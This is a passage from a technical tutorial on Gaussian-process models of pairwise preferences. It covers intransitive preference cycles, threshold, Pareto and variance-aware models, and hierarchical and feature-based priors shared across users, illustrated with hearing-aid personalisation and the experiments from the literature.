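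Williams and colleagues developed a related method that needs only $L-1$ functions, since only the differences between labels matter. They compared several methods on calibration, meaning whether predictions made with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time, and found large differences. Their method and the Dirichlet-based one were consistently the best calibrated and performed similarly, though theirs had the lowest calibration error on all three datasets with fewer than 300 items. They did not test a product of pairwise comparisons.

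One-versus-all is also still used. In its experiments, *TACC* fits a separate two-class Gaussian process for each class with the Laplace approximation, then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. This is simple and fast, but the rescaled probabilities do not come from a model of how one label is preferred to the others. *Rethinking Approximate Gaussian Inference in Classification* shows that rescaling probit outputs this way gives different probabilities from the multinomial probit even with two classes.

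The preference view is still used mainly because it makes computation easier. Snell and Zemel used the product of logistic comparisons for few-shot classification, where a system learns each new class from a handful of examples. They chose it because adding an extra random variable makes each logistic term Gaussian, which allows efficient sampling from the posterior. This method does not work directly on softmax.

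They also compared likelihoods on measurements of three iris species, with 1 to 30 training examples per species and 200 random splits for each size. The product did well on accuracy and on the Brier score, which measures the squared error of the probabilities. Plain regression on the labels was better calibrated with up to 15 examples per species, but the product was better with more. When they drew random utilities for five classes, the rescaled product gave overconfident probabilities with no training data, consistent with the three-class calculation above. Tuning the kernel can partly compensate for this, and their full method was well calibrated in the few-shot tests.

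For an ordinary classification problem, softmax or the Dirichlet-based method is now the more natural choice. Preference graphs are still useful when the data are already comparisons, such as a traveller's answers about trains, buses and cars, or when the data give different parts of a ranking for different people or items.

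## Answers that no single utility function can explain

The models so far treat every contradiction in a person's answers as noise around a fixed utility function. But answers can conflict for at least three reasons, and repeating the questions helps to tell them apart. A hearing-aid wearer who picks A over B seven times in ten is probably making random slips. One who picks each about equally often, or replies "I can't tell", may not hear a difference. A third wearer chooses A over B, B over C and C over A, and gives the same three answers every time, which random slips don't explain.

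Such a cycle can come from a sensible rule. Suppose the wearer cares about speech, comfort and music, and picks whichever setting is better on two of the three:

| | Speech | Comfort | Music |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 2 | 3 |

A beats B on speech and music, B beats C on speech and comfort, and C beats A on comfort and music. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), which covers the theory of training language models on preferences, similarly explains that human preferences can form cycles because different attributes dominate different comparisons.

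### What the standard model does with a cycle

Suppose the wearer gives each of these three answers ten times. Each setting then has ten wins and ten losses, so the upward and downward pushes on its utility cancel when all three utilities are equal. The Laplace approximation puts all three utilities at zero and gives each setting a 50% chance of winning any future comparison, although the wearer has never contradicted an earlier answer.

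Collecting more answers makes this worse. If the settings are unrelated under the prior and $\sqrt2\,\sigma = 1$, the thirty answers reduce the standard deviation of each utility gap from 1.41 to 0.32. The posterior then puts most of its probability on the wearer being almost indifferent. Tuning the noise level doesn't help either. The thirty answers are most probable when the utilities are equal, and even then their probability is only $2^{-30}$, about one in a billion. Maximising the evidence therefore increases the noise without limit. In a larger dataset, where all items share one $\sigma$, a few stable cycles can make the predictions for other pairs too cautious.

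### A prior on pairs of items

The ordinary preference kernel describes a function of two items that is always a difference of utilities, $g(x,y)=f(x)-f(y)$. Chau, González and Sejdinovic (2020), in *Learning Inconsistent Preferences with Gaussian Processes*, dropped $f$ and put the prior directly on $g$. They required only that $g$ be skew-symmetric, meaning that $g(x,y)=-g(y,x)$, so that the probabilities of the two possible answers add up to one. Their covariance is

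$$\mathrm{cov}\big(g(x,y),\,g(x',y')\big) = k(x,x')\,k(y,y') - k(x,y')\,k(y,x').$$

The first product is large when the two pairs match item for item, and the second is large when they match in reverse order. Other researchers had already used this kernel for games and sports, but not in a Gaussian process.

Three unrelated items, each with variance 1, show why the general kernel allows cycles. Under the ordinary kernel, $g(a,b)+g(b,c)+g(c,a)$ is always zero, so the three gaps cannot all be positive. Under the general kernel, the gaps are independent, and all eight combinations of signs are equally likely, including the two that form cycles.

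Each gap can then be estimated from its own ten answers. Because $g$ has a standard normal prior, $\Phi(g)$ is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The probability of ten identical answers is therefore 1/11, and the probability that the eleventh agrees with them is 11/12. The evidence for the whole cycle is $(1/11)^3$, or 1 in 1,331, compared with at most one in a billion under the ordinary kernel.

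Because of this flexibility, the general model needs more answers than the ordinary one when a single utility function does exist. If a wearer prefers A to B and B to C, and the settings are unrelated, the ordinary model predicts that A will probably beat C, while the general one still gives A a 50% chance. The general kernel does use similarity between items, so the gap is smaller when the settings are alike. If the three settings boost high frequencies by 10, 12 and 20 decibels, the noise-free answer "A rather than C" raises the probability of preferring B to C to 0.85 under the general kernel and 0.89 under the ordinary one. For unrelated settings, the same answer raises it to 0.67 under the ordinary kernel but leaves it at 0.5 under the general one, because under that kernel C's loss to A doesn't affect the predictions for C's other comparisons.

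The general model also has no utilities, so it has no built-in ranking, and there may be no item that beats all the others. It has to use the pair formulation, which is slow when people have compared many pairs.

### What the experiments found

Chau and colleagues simulated contests between 30 players with five features each. They divided the players into one, two or five hidden groups and used a different utility function for each pairing of groups to decide the contests. With more groups, the ordinary model became much less accurate, while the general model's accuracy changed little. With one group, and therefore a single utility function, the ordinary model did better when there were few comparisons. Benavoli, Azzimonti and Piga (2023), in *Learning Choice Functions with Gaussian Processes*, repeated the simulation and also found the ordinary model more accurate when there was only one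 utility function.

The researchers then tried four real datasets, training on 70% of the comparisons and testing on the rest. The table gives the average accuracy over 20 trials:

| Dataset | Items | Comparisons | General kernel | Ordinary kernel | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chameleon contests | 35 | 104 | 78% | 51% | 71% |
| Flat lizard contests | 77 | 100 | 83% | 80% | 77% |
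| American football | 32 | 213 per season | 59% | 51% | 65% |
| Citations between papers | 1,025 | 1,000 | 74% | 66% | 62% |

The general kernel outperformed the ordinary one on every dataset, and the difference was significant on all but the lizard dataset. Chau and colleagues took this as evidence that real preferences often don't fit any single ranking.

The logistic regression in the last column used the features of both items and saw each pair in both orders. By symmetry, it reduces to a linear utility function, a weighted sum of each item's features, so it cannot represent a cycle. Yet it reached 71% on the chameleons, where the ordinary Gaussian process was hardly better than guessing, and had the highest accuracy on football. The ordinary model may therefore have failed on these two datasets more because of its kernel or its fitting than because of cycles. Papers nearly always cite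 older papers, so publication date would be an almost perfect utility function for the citations. The general kernel can evidently also improve predictions where there are hardly any cycles.

### Thresholds and ties

When differences are too small to notice, the just-noticeable-difference model is a simpler repair. With noise added to its threshold $\delta$, it gives

$$P(x \succ y) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{f(x)-f(y)-\delta}{\sqrt2\,\sigma}\right),$$

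and the probability left over after both possible preferences belongs to "I can't tell". If $\delta=\sqrt2\,\sigma$, a wearer comparing two equally good settings replies "I can't tell" 68% of the time. When the gap is twice $\delta$, they pick the better setting 84% of the time.

Recording a tie is better than forcing a choice or discarding it. In the noise-free version of the home-temperature example, Benavoli replaced two of Alice's 19 forced choices with "no noticeable difference". The model then gave a high probability that she preferred 20 degrees to 18, which had been uncertain before. But a threshold doesn't explain a stable cycle. Each preference in the cycle would require a drop in utility of more than $\delta$, and the utility can't return to its starting value after three drops.

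### Several utilities at once

If the wearer can combine speech, comfort and music into a weighted sum, that sum is an ordinary utility function and nothing needs repair. Otherwise, the model can give each criterion its own function. Benavoli and his two co-authors assume that a person rejects an item only if another is better on every criterion, which economists call Pareto dominance. For two items and $d$ criteria, the probability of a clear preference is

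$$P(x\succ y)=\prod_{i=1}^{d}\Phi\!\left(\frac{u_i(x)-u_i(y)}{\sigma}\right),$$

and the remaining probability goes to keeping both. None of the three settings in the first table dominates another, so this wearer would keep all three. The questionnaire has to allow that answer.

Benavoli and colleagues tested the model on five datasets with three measured outcomes each, such as the roughness, strength and elongation of 3D-printed parts. Its accuracy was between 88% and 93%. The test favoured it, because the researchers generated the answers by the Pareto rule and had to turn every "both" into a forced choice for the other models. When they did so by majority vote among the three outcomes, which can produce cycles, the ordinary kernel averaged 87.2% and the general one 86.6%, so a single utility predicted these answers no worse than a model that allows cycles. The researchers chose the number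 of utilities by how well the model predicted left-out choices, and got three every time.

Criteria can also change between occasions. Suppose a wearer ranks the settings A, B, C at home, B, C, A in traffic and C, A, B at concerts, and the three situations are equally common. Overall, the wearer then prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, each two thirds of the time, although every answer follows a consistent ranking. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) explains cycles in language models' choices the same way. The simplest remedy is to record the situation and use it as a feature.

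Such mixtures can explain only weak cycles, because they must satisfy

$$P(a\succ b)+P(b\succ c)-P(a\succ c)\le 1.$$

The wearer with three situations just meets this limit, while the wearer who never wavers exceeds it, with $1+1-0=2$. *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences* applied the test to brain-damaged patients and found what its title states. For up to five items, if every triple meets the limit, some mixture of rankings fits.

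### Noise that varies between items

*Heteroscedastic Preferential Bayesian Optimization with Informative Noise Distributions* (Sinaga, Martinelli and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a chemist who easily compares molecules related to glucose but struggles with a less familiar family. A model that assumes equal noise for every option can't represent this difference. If A beats B in 80% of trials and B beats C in 60%, the model predicts that A beats C in 86%. If the person's impression of C is very erratic, the true figure could be close to 60%.

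The natural extension gives each item a mean utility $r$ and a standard deviation $s$:

$$P(x \succ y)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{r(x)-r(y)}{\sqrt{s(x)^2+s(y)^2}}\right).$$

Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) studied this formula in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, applying it to reward models, which score a language model's responses during training. They point out that comparisons alone don't determine $r$ and $s$. As in the ordinary model, the zero point and the unit are arbitrary and can be fixed by convention. With three items, that still leaves four unknowns and only three pairwise win rates to determine them. For example, an even split between two items shows that their means are equal but doesn't show how erratic either item is.

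Their solution is to ask, for each response, whether its quality exceeds a low threshold $\tau_1$ and a high threshold $\tau_2$. If the probabilities of "yes" are $q_1$ and $q_2$, and $z_k=\Phi^{-1}(q_k)$, then

$$s=\frac{\tau_2-\tau_1}{z_1-z_2},\qquad r=\tau_1+s\,z_1.$$

For example, if the thresholds are 0 and 1, a setting that passes the first 84% of the time and the second 50% of the time has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. A setting that passes them 69% and 50% of the time has the same mean but a standard deviation of 2.

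After training on the MultiPref dataset, a Bradley-Terry model chose the better response 71.7% of the time on one benchmark, the model with variances 73.2%, and the versions with these "anchors" between 78.4% and 82.1%. On a second benchmark, at least two of the three anchored versions did worse than Bradley-Terry. The anchor labels came from existing reward models and language models used as judges, so some of the improvement may come from information about quality already in those models.

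### Testing for a single utility

The most useful test is to fit the ordinary and general kernels to the same answers, tune each separately, and compare the average of $-\ln p$ on answers left out of the training data. It is best to leave out every answer about certain pairs. If the wearer with the stable cycle has not yet compared C with A, the ordinary model will confidently infer from the other pairs that A is preferred, and be wrong all ten times. If the wearer's preferences are transitive, this kind of inference gives the ordinary model an advantage. The comparison should also include a linear kernel, since a linear utility did well on the chameleons and football.

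A second test is to count cycles. Someone who answers at random produces a cycle in a quarter of triples, a baseline that *Female mate choice in convict cichlids is transitive* uses for fish. If a wearer compares 60 random pairs of 20 settings once each, about 35 triples will have all three comparisons, and random answers would produce cycles in about nine of them. A wearer with a noisy utility function should produce fewer. One can estimate that number by repeatedly simulating answers to the same questions from the fitted ordinary model and counting the cycles in each simulation.

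Counting circular triples can miss a lot, because it ignores how one-sided the answers are. Singh and Davidov (2026), in *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data*, simulated 30 items with ten numerical comparisons per pair and planted two circular triples. The classical count detected a problem in 7.8% of simulations, barely more than the 5% expected by chance. Their test, which sums the squared differences between the observed margins and those implied by one score per item, detected it in 81.8%. For yes-or-no answers, one can similarly compare observed and fitted win rates. Neither approach works if the compared pairs never form a loop, so the questions must include some complete triples.

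Singh and Davidov rejected a single scale for all nine seasons of professional basketball they examined, though injuries and home advantage might partly explain this result. True violations seem to be less common in preference experiments. *Advancing preference testing in humans and animals* cites analyses that found them relatively scarce.

Failing to find cycles doesn't prove that there are none. Toyoda (2026), in *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity*, instead assumes a violation until the data rule it out. By the paper's formula, a test of three items at the 5% level needs about six answers per pair if the better item wins 90% of the time, but about 105 if it wins 60%. A clinic with 60 answers about 20 settings has far too few to confirm that a wearer's preferences are transitive.

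### Why impose a single utility anyway

Benavoli argues that modelling the reasons for apparent irrationality, such as noise, thresholds and several criteria, is more insightful and more accurate than assuming that the person is irrational. The general kernel can predict a cycle but does not indicate its cause.

The ordinary model also has a practical justification, because the clinic has to program one setting and a cycle doesn't identify a best one. If a wearer prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, the model rates the three as equally good, which predicts the next answer poorly but is a reasonable basis for the decision. If all three beat a fourth setting, D, the model will still rank D last. A clinic that needs the general kernel for accurate predictions can recover a ranking by averaging each setting's chance of winning against all the others, but the clinic, not the wearer, is then choosing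 that average.

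## Learning a common prior from many users

An established hearing-aid clinic may have thousands of answers from earlier wearers, but the models so far don't use them. Each new wearer's model starts from a prior with mean zero, so their first few dozen answers may only confirm what nearly everyone prefers. The clinic could instead pool all the answers and fit one utility function to them, but then a new wearer's 20 answers would hardly change that function.

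A hierarchical model gives each user a separate utility function but draws all the functions from the same Gaussian prior, whose mean and covariance it learns from earlier users. The mean describes what people tend to like, and the covariance describes how much they differ and which differences tend to occur together. A new user's answers update this prior in the usual way.

### A prior on weights

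Birlutiu, Groot and Heskes (2009), in *Multi-Task Preference Learning with an Application to Hearing-Aid Personalization*, developed this model for pairwise comparisons. It assumes a fixed set of $N$ items, the same for all users. The utility function of user $j$ is a weighted sum of kernel functions, one centred on each item:

$$f_j(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{N}\alpha_{ji}\,k(x,x_i).$$

A positive weight $\alpha_{ji}$ raises the utility of item $i$ and of similar items. Since the $N$ weights determine the whole function, a prior on functions becomes a prior on vectors of numbers. Every user's weights come from the same Gaussian:

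$$\boldsymbol\alpha_j\sim\mathcal N(\boldsymbol\mu,\,V).$$

The likelihood is the logistic one of the Bradley-Terry model, though the probit would work too.

On the $N$ known items, this is a Gaussian process written in a different way. If $\Sigma$ is the kernel matrix of the items, a user's utilities are $\mathbf f=\Sigma\boldsymbol\alpha$, with mean $\Sigma\boldsymbol\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma V\Sigma$. Choosing $V=\Sigma^{-1}$ gives

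$$\Sigma\,\Sigma^{-1}\,\Sigma=\Sigma,$$

which is the covariance under the ordinary prior. When $\Sigma$ has an inverse, a suitable $\boldsymbol\mu$ can also reproduce any prior mean.

The learned $V$ can differ from $\Sigma^{-1}$, so it can capture patterns that the kernel misses. For example, two settings with very different parameter values may appeal to the same users. A kernel based on distance would treat the utilities of these settings as nearly uncorrelated, but the model can learn from many users' answers that they are correlated.

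### Learning the mean and covariance

If the earlier users' weights were known, $\boldsymbol\mu$ and $V$ would simply be their average and their covariance. But each user's answers only narrow the weights down, and how far they do so depends on the prior. The expectation-maximisation algorithm deals with this circularity by alternating between the users and the prior. For $M$ users, it goes as follows:

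1. Start with a guess for the prior, such as mean zero and $V=I$.
2. Fit each user separately under the current prior, using the Laplace approximation or expectation propagation. This gives user $j$ a posterior mean $\mathbf a_j$ and covariance $V_j$ for the weights.
3. Set the new prior mean to the average of the users' means, $\boldsymbol\mu=\frac1M\sum_j\mathbf a_j$.
4. Set the new prior covariance to the average covariance within users plus the spread of the users' means:

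$$V=\frac1M\sum_{j=1}^{M}V_j+\frac1M\sum_{j=1}^{M}(\mathbf a_j-\boldsymbol\mu)(\mathbf a_j-\boldsymbol\mu)^{\top}.$$

5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the prior stops changing.

The covariance in step 4 needs both the spread of the users' means and the within-user term. The means are only estimates, and the prior pulls them towards each other, so their spread alone would understate how much people differ. *Learning Gaussian Process Kernels via Hierarchical Bayes* (Schwaighofer, Tresp and Yu, 2004) uses the same kind of algorithm for ratings and describes the within-user term as a correction for this. Its version converged in four to six rounds.

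Steps 3 and 4 are equivalent to averaging the users' posterior densities and replacing the result with the single Gaussian that has the same mean and covariance. If the posteriors are exact, no round can make the prior fit the data worse, and the algorithm converges to a local maximum. Approximate posteriors remove that guarantee, but Birlutiu (2011), in *Machine Learning for Pairwise Data*, reports that the algorithm usually works well in practice. The algorithm scales well to many users because its running time grows linearly with their number, though it also grows with the cube of the number of items.

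### An example with three earlier users

Consider just the utility gap between two settings, $a$ and $b$, with a probit likelihood and $\sqrt2\,\sigma=1$. Three earlier users have posterior means of 1.0, 0.4 and 1.6 for this gap, each with variance 0.5. The new prior for the gap then has

$$\text{mean}=\frac{1.0+0.4+1.6}{3}=1.0,\qquad \text{variance}=0.5+\frac{0^2+0.6^2+0.6^2}{3}=0.74.$$

Before a new user has answered anything, the model predicts that they will pick $a$ with probability

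$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{1.0}{\sqrt{1+0.74}}\right)=0.776,$$

compared with 0.5 under a prior with mean zero. The new user can soon overrule the others. If they pick $b$, the probability that they pick $a$ next time falls to 0.58, and if they pick $b$ again, it falls to 0.46.

The covariance lets a user's answer about one pair of settings change the prediction for another pair. Suppose the same three users have means of 0, −0.6 and 0.6 for the gap between two other settings, $c$ and $d$, again with variance 0.5 and with errors unrelated to those for the first gap. The average is zero, so the initial probability that the new user prefers $c$ to $d$ is 0.5. Users who like $a$ more than average also like $c$ more than average, and the two gaps have a covariance of 0.24. If the new user picks $b$ over $a$, the probability that they prefer $c$ drops to 0.43. If they pick $a$, it rises only to 0.52,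 because that answer was expected and so gives less information about them.

### Keeping the covariance reasonable

With few users, the algorithm can converge to a prior in which all users are identical. Suppose the three users' figures came from a first round that started with mean 0 and variance 1, and treat each user's answers as one Gaussian measurement of the gap. The measurements are then 2.0, 0.8 and 3.2, each with an error variance of 1. A second round gives the prior a mean of 1.43 and a variance of 0.60. Over further rounds, the mean approaches 2.0 and the variance slowly shrinks to zero, because the measurements have a variance of only 0.96, which error alone could produce if the users were identical. The model would then give a new user a 98% chance of picking $a$, and no number of contrary answers would change its estimate of the gap.

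Birlutiu and her co-authors prevent this with a penalty based on the inverse-Wishart distribution, a standard prior for covariance matrices. With the settings in their experiments, the penalty works like one imaginary extra user whose contribution to the covariance is the identity matrix:

$$V=\frac{1}{M+1}\left[\,I+\sum_{j=1}^{M}V_j+\sum_{j=1}^{M}(\mathbf a_j-\boldsymbol\mu)(\mathbf a_j-\boldsymbol\mu)^{\top}\right].$$

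In the example, the variance now settles at 0.66 instead of zero, and the predicted chance that a new user picks $a$ is 94%. With hundreds of users, one imaginary user makes little difference.

The identity matrix pulls the covariance of the utilities towards $\Sigma^2$, which favours smoother functions than $\Sigma$ does. For the three settings that boost high frequencies by 10, 12 and 20 decibels, the correlation between the utilities of the first two is 0.88 under $\Sigma$ and 0.99 under $\Sigma^2$. *Multi-Task Preference Learning with Gaussian Processes*, a shorter first account of the method by Birlutiu, Groot and Heskes, uses $\Sigma^{-1}$ instead of the identity, which pulls the learned prior towards the ordinary Gaussian process.

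Some variances can also grow without limit when there are very many weights. To prevent this, the researchers add a small constant $\beta$ to the diagonal of $V^{-1}$ after each round and invert the result. This turns a variance of $v$ in any principal direction of $V$ into $v/(1+\beta v)$, which is always below $1/\beta$. With $\beta=0.01$, a variance of 1 becomes 0.99, and a variance of a million becomes just under 100.

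### The hearing-aid experiment

The researchers tested the model on judgments of sound quality from 14 people with normal hearing and 18 with hearing loss. The listeners heard sentences with three kinds of distortion that hearing aids can introduce: added noise, peak clipping (which cuts off the loudest parts of the sound wave) and centre clipping (which removes the quietest parts). Each distortion had eight levels, making 24 conditions. Each listener made 576 comparisons, covering all the pairs of conditions.

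The researchers left out one listener at a time and learned the prior from the others in the same group. They then trained two models on some of the left-out listener's answers and tested them on the rest. One model started from the learned prior and the other from a flat prior, a Gaussian with a very large variance.

They measured success in an unusual way, by counting how often the two models made different predictions and then calculating how often the model with the learned prior was right in those cases. When two models disagree about a comparison, exactly one of them is right, so 50% would mean that the learned prior made no difference to overall accuracy. The gain in overall accuracy depends on both figures. If the models disagree on 10% of comparisons and the model with the learned prior is right in 70% of those, it alone is right on 7% of all comparisons and the other model alone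 is right on 3%, a gain of four percentage points.

The learned prior did significantly better when few of the listener's answers were available. As the answers accumulated, the difference between the models shrank, because the listener's own data outweighed either prior. The learned prior therefore helps most in a clinic that can ask only a few questions. The results were similar for different length-scales.

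However, the flat prior was a weak baseline. It allows a user to value similar sounds very differently, so a model that starts from it needs many answers before it generalises well. A Gaussian process with mean zero and a well-chosen kernel would have been a stronger baseline, and some of the measured gain may come from having any sensible prior.

In her thesis, Birlutiu reported ordinary accuracy and added a third model, which pooled everyone's answers. Pooling worked well for listeners with normal hearing but badly for those with hearing loss, whose preferences varied much more. The pooled model's accuracy did not change as the left-out listener's answers were added. The other 17 listeners with hearing loss had supplied 9,792 answers, so even 115 answers from the left-out listener, a fifth of that listener's data, made up only about 1% of the total. The hierarchical model avoids this because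 the other listeners affect the left-out one only through the prior.

Groot, Heskes and colleagues (2011), in *Predicting preference judgments of individual normal and hearing-impaired listeners with Gaussian processes*, found the same contrast between the groups in these data. Fitting a model to each individual significantly improved predictions for the listeners with hearing loss. Those listeners also judged some distortions nonlinearly, most clearly when comparing sentences with different amounts of peak clipping. This fits the finding in Birlutiu's thesis that a Gaussian kernel was better overall than a linear one. A clinic's patients are like the listeners with hearing loss, so a single model of the average listener would be a poor choice for them.

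### New items

The weighted sum matches the ordinary Gaussian process only on the known items. Suppose the settings with boosts of 10 and 12 decibels are known and the one with 20 is new. An ordinary Gaussian process gives the utility of the new setting a variance of 1. If $\mathbf k$ lists its covariances with the known settings, the weighted sum with $V=\Sigma^{-1}$ gives it a variance of

$$\mathbf k^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\mathbf k=0.04.$$

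Both kernel functions are close to zero at 20 decibels, so their weighted sum is usually also close to zero. The model therefore predicts a utility near zero for the new setting with very little uncertainty, even though nobody has heard it.

The weighted-sum form comes from *Learning Gaussian Processes from Multiple Tasks* by Yu, Tresp and Schwaighofer (2005), who also suggested a partial remedy. They average the learned covariance with the original kernel, weighting the covariance by the number of users and the kernel by the weight of the penalty. They describe this choice as rather empirical. With 13 earlier users and a penalty worth one user, it would raise the variance of the new setting from 0.04 to 0.11, still far below 1.

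In their experiments, sharing helped more on items that at least one user had labelled. The task was to recognise 50 news topics, with topics as the users and documents as the items. Each topic had labels for a random 300 of the 1,000 training documents. The measure was the chance that a document on the topic ranks above one that is not. For documents with a label from at least one topic, sharing raised this chance from 77.1% with separate linear models to 82.6%. Over all the remaining documents, most of which had no labels, it rose only from 75.6% to 77.3%.

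Schwaighofer and colleagues met the same difficulty with paintings. They had ratings of 642 paintings from 190 people, who rated 89 each on average. Given 20 ratings from a person, their method predicted that person's opinions of other paintings in the collection well. It did much worse on paintings outside the collection, where it had to rely on colour and texture, which are poor predictors of whether someone will like a painting. The numerical features of a hearing-aid setting are probably more informative, but it is safest for a clinic to test all its patients on the same panel of settings. Patients need not all answer the same questions, as long as enough of them have judged the same settings.

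### How many earlier users are enough

A covariance matrix for 24 items has 300 distinct entries, and the hearing-aid experiment had at most 17 listeners to learn them from. The means of 17 listeners can differ from their average in at most 16 independent directions. In the remaining eight directions, the learned covariance comes entirely from the uncertainty about each listener and from the penalty. If the answers carry no information about some direction, each listener's posterior variance there equals the prior variance, so averaging them leaves the learned variance the same as in the previous round unless the penalty changes it.

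In *Collaborative Ordinal Regression*, Yu, Yu and colleagues (2006) found that priors learned from more users gave better predictions for new users. They used film ratings and learned the priors from between 50 and 200 users. They also suggested extending the approach to pairwise comparisons, which Birlutiu and her co-authors did three years later.

They also compared separate models for 100 users with models that shared a prior. On a set of ratings from 1 to 5, where the only features were the films' genres, sharing cut the average error from 1.13 to 0.88 when each user had supplied ten ratings, and from 0.89 to 0.78 when each had supplied 50. On a second set, with ratings from 1 to 6 and thousands of words describing each film, sharing cut the error by 0.01 with ten ratings per user and by 0.05 with 50. The benefit on this second set grew with the number of ratings, probably because the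 prior was learned from users who had each rated only that many films. A learned prior is more useful when a new user has given few answers, but it is less accurate if the earlier users also gave few.

These figures come from models that treated ratings as numbers with Gaussian noise. With the threshold model for grades, which is closer to the probit model for comparisons, sharing barely reduced the average error, from 0.931 to 0.929 on the first set with ten ratings per user. The size of the gain evidently depends on the likelihood and on how well the separate models perform.

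### Users who form distinct groups

A single Gaussian has one peak, so it describes users poorly when they fall into opposing camps. Suppose half of the users prefer $a$ to $b$ with a utility gap of 2, and the other half prefer $b$ to $a$ with the same gap. The learned prior has mean 0 and variance 4, so it is highest at a gap of zero, even though no user has a gap near zero. After a new user picks $a$ once, this prior gives a probability of 0.80 that they will pick it again. A prior with two separate groups gives 0.96, because one answer is nearly enough to show which group the user belongs to.

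The average can also mislead, because at a fixed noise level more consistent users get larger estimated gaps and so have more influence on it. If one user prefers $a$ by 4 and another prefers $b$ by 1, the prior mean favours $a$ by 1.5. Even if both gaps are known exactly, the model gives a new user a 71% chance of picking $a$, although the two earlier users were evenly divided.

Birlutiu and her co-authors grouped the listeners by hand, separating those with normal hearing from those with hearing loss. They saw no reason to divide the listeners further after plotting the individual estimates, but they suggested that an algorithm could find the groups in other data.

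Abbasnejad, Sanner and colleagues, in *Learning Community-Based Preferences via Dirichlet Process Mixtures of Gaussian Processes*, developed such an algorithm for pairwise comparisons. Each group, or "community", has one utility function with its own Gaussian process prior, and a Dirichlet process (a prior over ways of dividing people into groups) leaves the number of groups open. Abbasnejad (2017), in *Scalable Loss-calibrated Bayesian Decision Theory and Preference Learning*, describes how to fit it by alternating between two steps:

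1. Given the current groups, fit a utility function to the combined answers of each group by expectation propagation, and tune the group's kernel.
2. Take each user in turn and draw a new group for them at random. The probability of joining an existing group is proportional to the number of other members times the probability of the user's answers under that group's utility function. For a new group, a constant $\lambda$ replaces the number of members.

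Suppose one group has ten members, another has five, and $\lambda=1$. A user's answers have probability 0.02 under the first group, 0.08 under the second and 0.01 under a new one. Multiplying these by the group sizes, and by $\lambda$ for the new group, gives 0.20, 0.40 and 0.01. The user joins the second group with probability $0.40/0.61 \approx 0.66$, because it is half the size of the first but makes the answers four times as probable.

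In a simulation with 60 users in four groups, the algorithm recovered the groups exactly. It then found seven groups among 60 Americans who had compared ten cars. One group mostly chose hybrid saloons with manual gearboxes, and another chose automatic SUVs with large engines. The algorithm correctly predicted 64% of the held-back answers about cars and 62% of those in a survey about types of sushi. A slower model that linked users through their features was about as accurate, but its results were harder to interpret.

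Unlike the hierarchical prior, this model assumes that everyone in a group has the same utility function and treats any remaining differences as noise. Listeners with hearing loss differed too much to be modeled this way as a single group. A natural combination would give each group its own Gaussian prior, with a mean and a covariance, so that members could still differ. Each covariance would then be estimated from fewer users, which would make the penalty more important.

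## Linking users through their features or through shared preference functions

The hierarchical prior treats each new user as a random draw from the population. But a hearing-aid clinic usually has the wearer's age and an audiogram, a chart of the quietest sounds they can hear at each pitch. If people with similar audiograms like similar settings, these features can improve predictions before the wearer has made any comparisons. Even if they don't, a model can look for users whose answers follow the same pattern, which requires no features.

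### One Gaussian process over users and items

Bonilla, Guo and Sanner (2010), in *Gaussian Process Preference Elicitation*, replaced the users' separate utility functions with a single function $f(t,x)$, the utility of an item with features $x$ for a user with features $t$. Its Gaussian process prior has mean zero and a covariance that multiplies two kernels:

$$\mathrm{cov}\big(f(t,x),\,f(t',x')\big)=k_U(t,t')\;k_I(x,x').$$

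The user kernel $k_U$ measures how similar two users are, and the item kernel $k_I$ does the same for items. Two users' utilities for two items covary strongly only when both the users and the items are similar. The probit likelihood stays the same, because each answer still compares one user's utilities for two items.

Take the earlier example in which a wearer picks setting $a$ over $b$. The two utilities are independent with variance 1, and $\sigma^2=\tfrac12$, so this wearer will pick $a$ again with probability 0.732. A second wearer has answered nothing, but the user kernel gives the two wearers a similarity of 0.6. Each wearer's utility gap has variance 2, and the covariance between the two gaps is $0.6\times2=1.2$. Noise raises each variance to 3, so the noisy gaps have a correlation of 0.4 and

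$$P(\text{second wearer picks } a)=\frac12+\frac{\arcsin(0.4)}{\pi}=0.631.$$

The two kinds of similarity also combine. Neither wearer has heard setting $c$, whose utility has covariance 0.8 with that of $a$ and 0 with that of $b$. The model gives the second wearer a 0.617 chance of preferring $c$ to $b$. (These values are exact. Bonilla and colleagues used the Laplace approximation, which gives 0.611 instead of 0.631.)

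If we list the utilities user by user, their covariance matrix is the Kronecker product of the two kernel matrices, $\Sigma=K_U\otimes K_I$. It consists of one block for each pair of users, and each block is the item matrix multiplied by that pair's similarity. For the two wearers,

$$\Sigma=\begin{pmatrix}K_I & 0.6\,K_I\\ 0.6\,K_I & K_I\end{pmatrix}.$$

With 50 users and 100 settings, $\Sigma$ has 25 million entries, but it is the Kronecker product of a 50 × 50 matrix and a 100 × 100 matrix, so its inverse is the Kronecker product of their inverses. This shortcut works only for the prior. Fitting the model means inverting $\Sigma^{-1}+\Lambda$, where $\Lambda$ is the curvature matrix of the answers, and $\Lambda$ lacks this Kronecker structure because users answer different questions in different ways. Bonilla and colleagues save time by leaving out every combination of user and item that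 doesn't appear in any answer.

### Placing a new user by features alone

Every user feature and every item feature has its own length-scale. The researchers chose all the length-scales by maximising the marginal likelihood of the earlier users' answers, so nobody has to specify which features make users alike. If wearers' tastes vary with their audiograms but not with their ages, the length-scale for age will become long and age will stop affecting the similarities. The hyperparameters stay fixed when a new user arrives, because retuning them after every answer would take too long.

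The estimated utility of item $x$ for a new user with features $t_*$ is

$$\mu(t_*,x)=\sum_{u}k_U(t_*,t_u)\sum_{i}k_I(x,x_i)\,b_{ui},$$

where $b_{ui}$ is the net push of user $u$'s answers on their utility for item $i$, as in the model for one person. Each earlier user's answers count in proportion to that user's similarity to the new one. Once the new user starts answering, their own answers enter the sum with a similarity of 1.

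Estimating so many length-scales from few users is risky. In the sushi data that Bonilla and colleagues used, each user had 85 features, many of them indicators of region, and the training set had only 50 users. The tuned model still gave better recommendations than the model with its initial settings.

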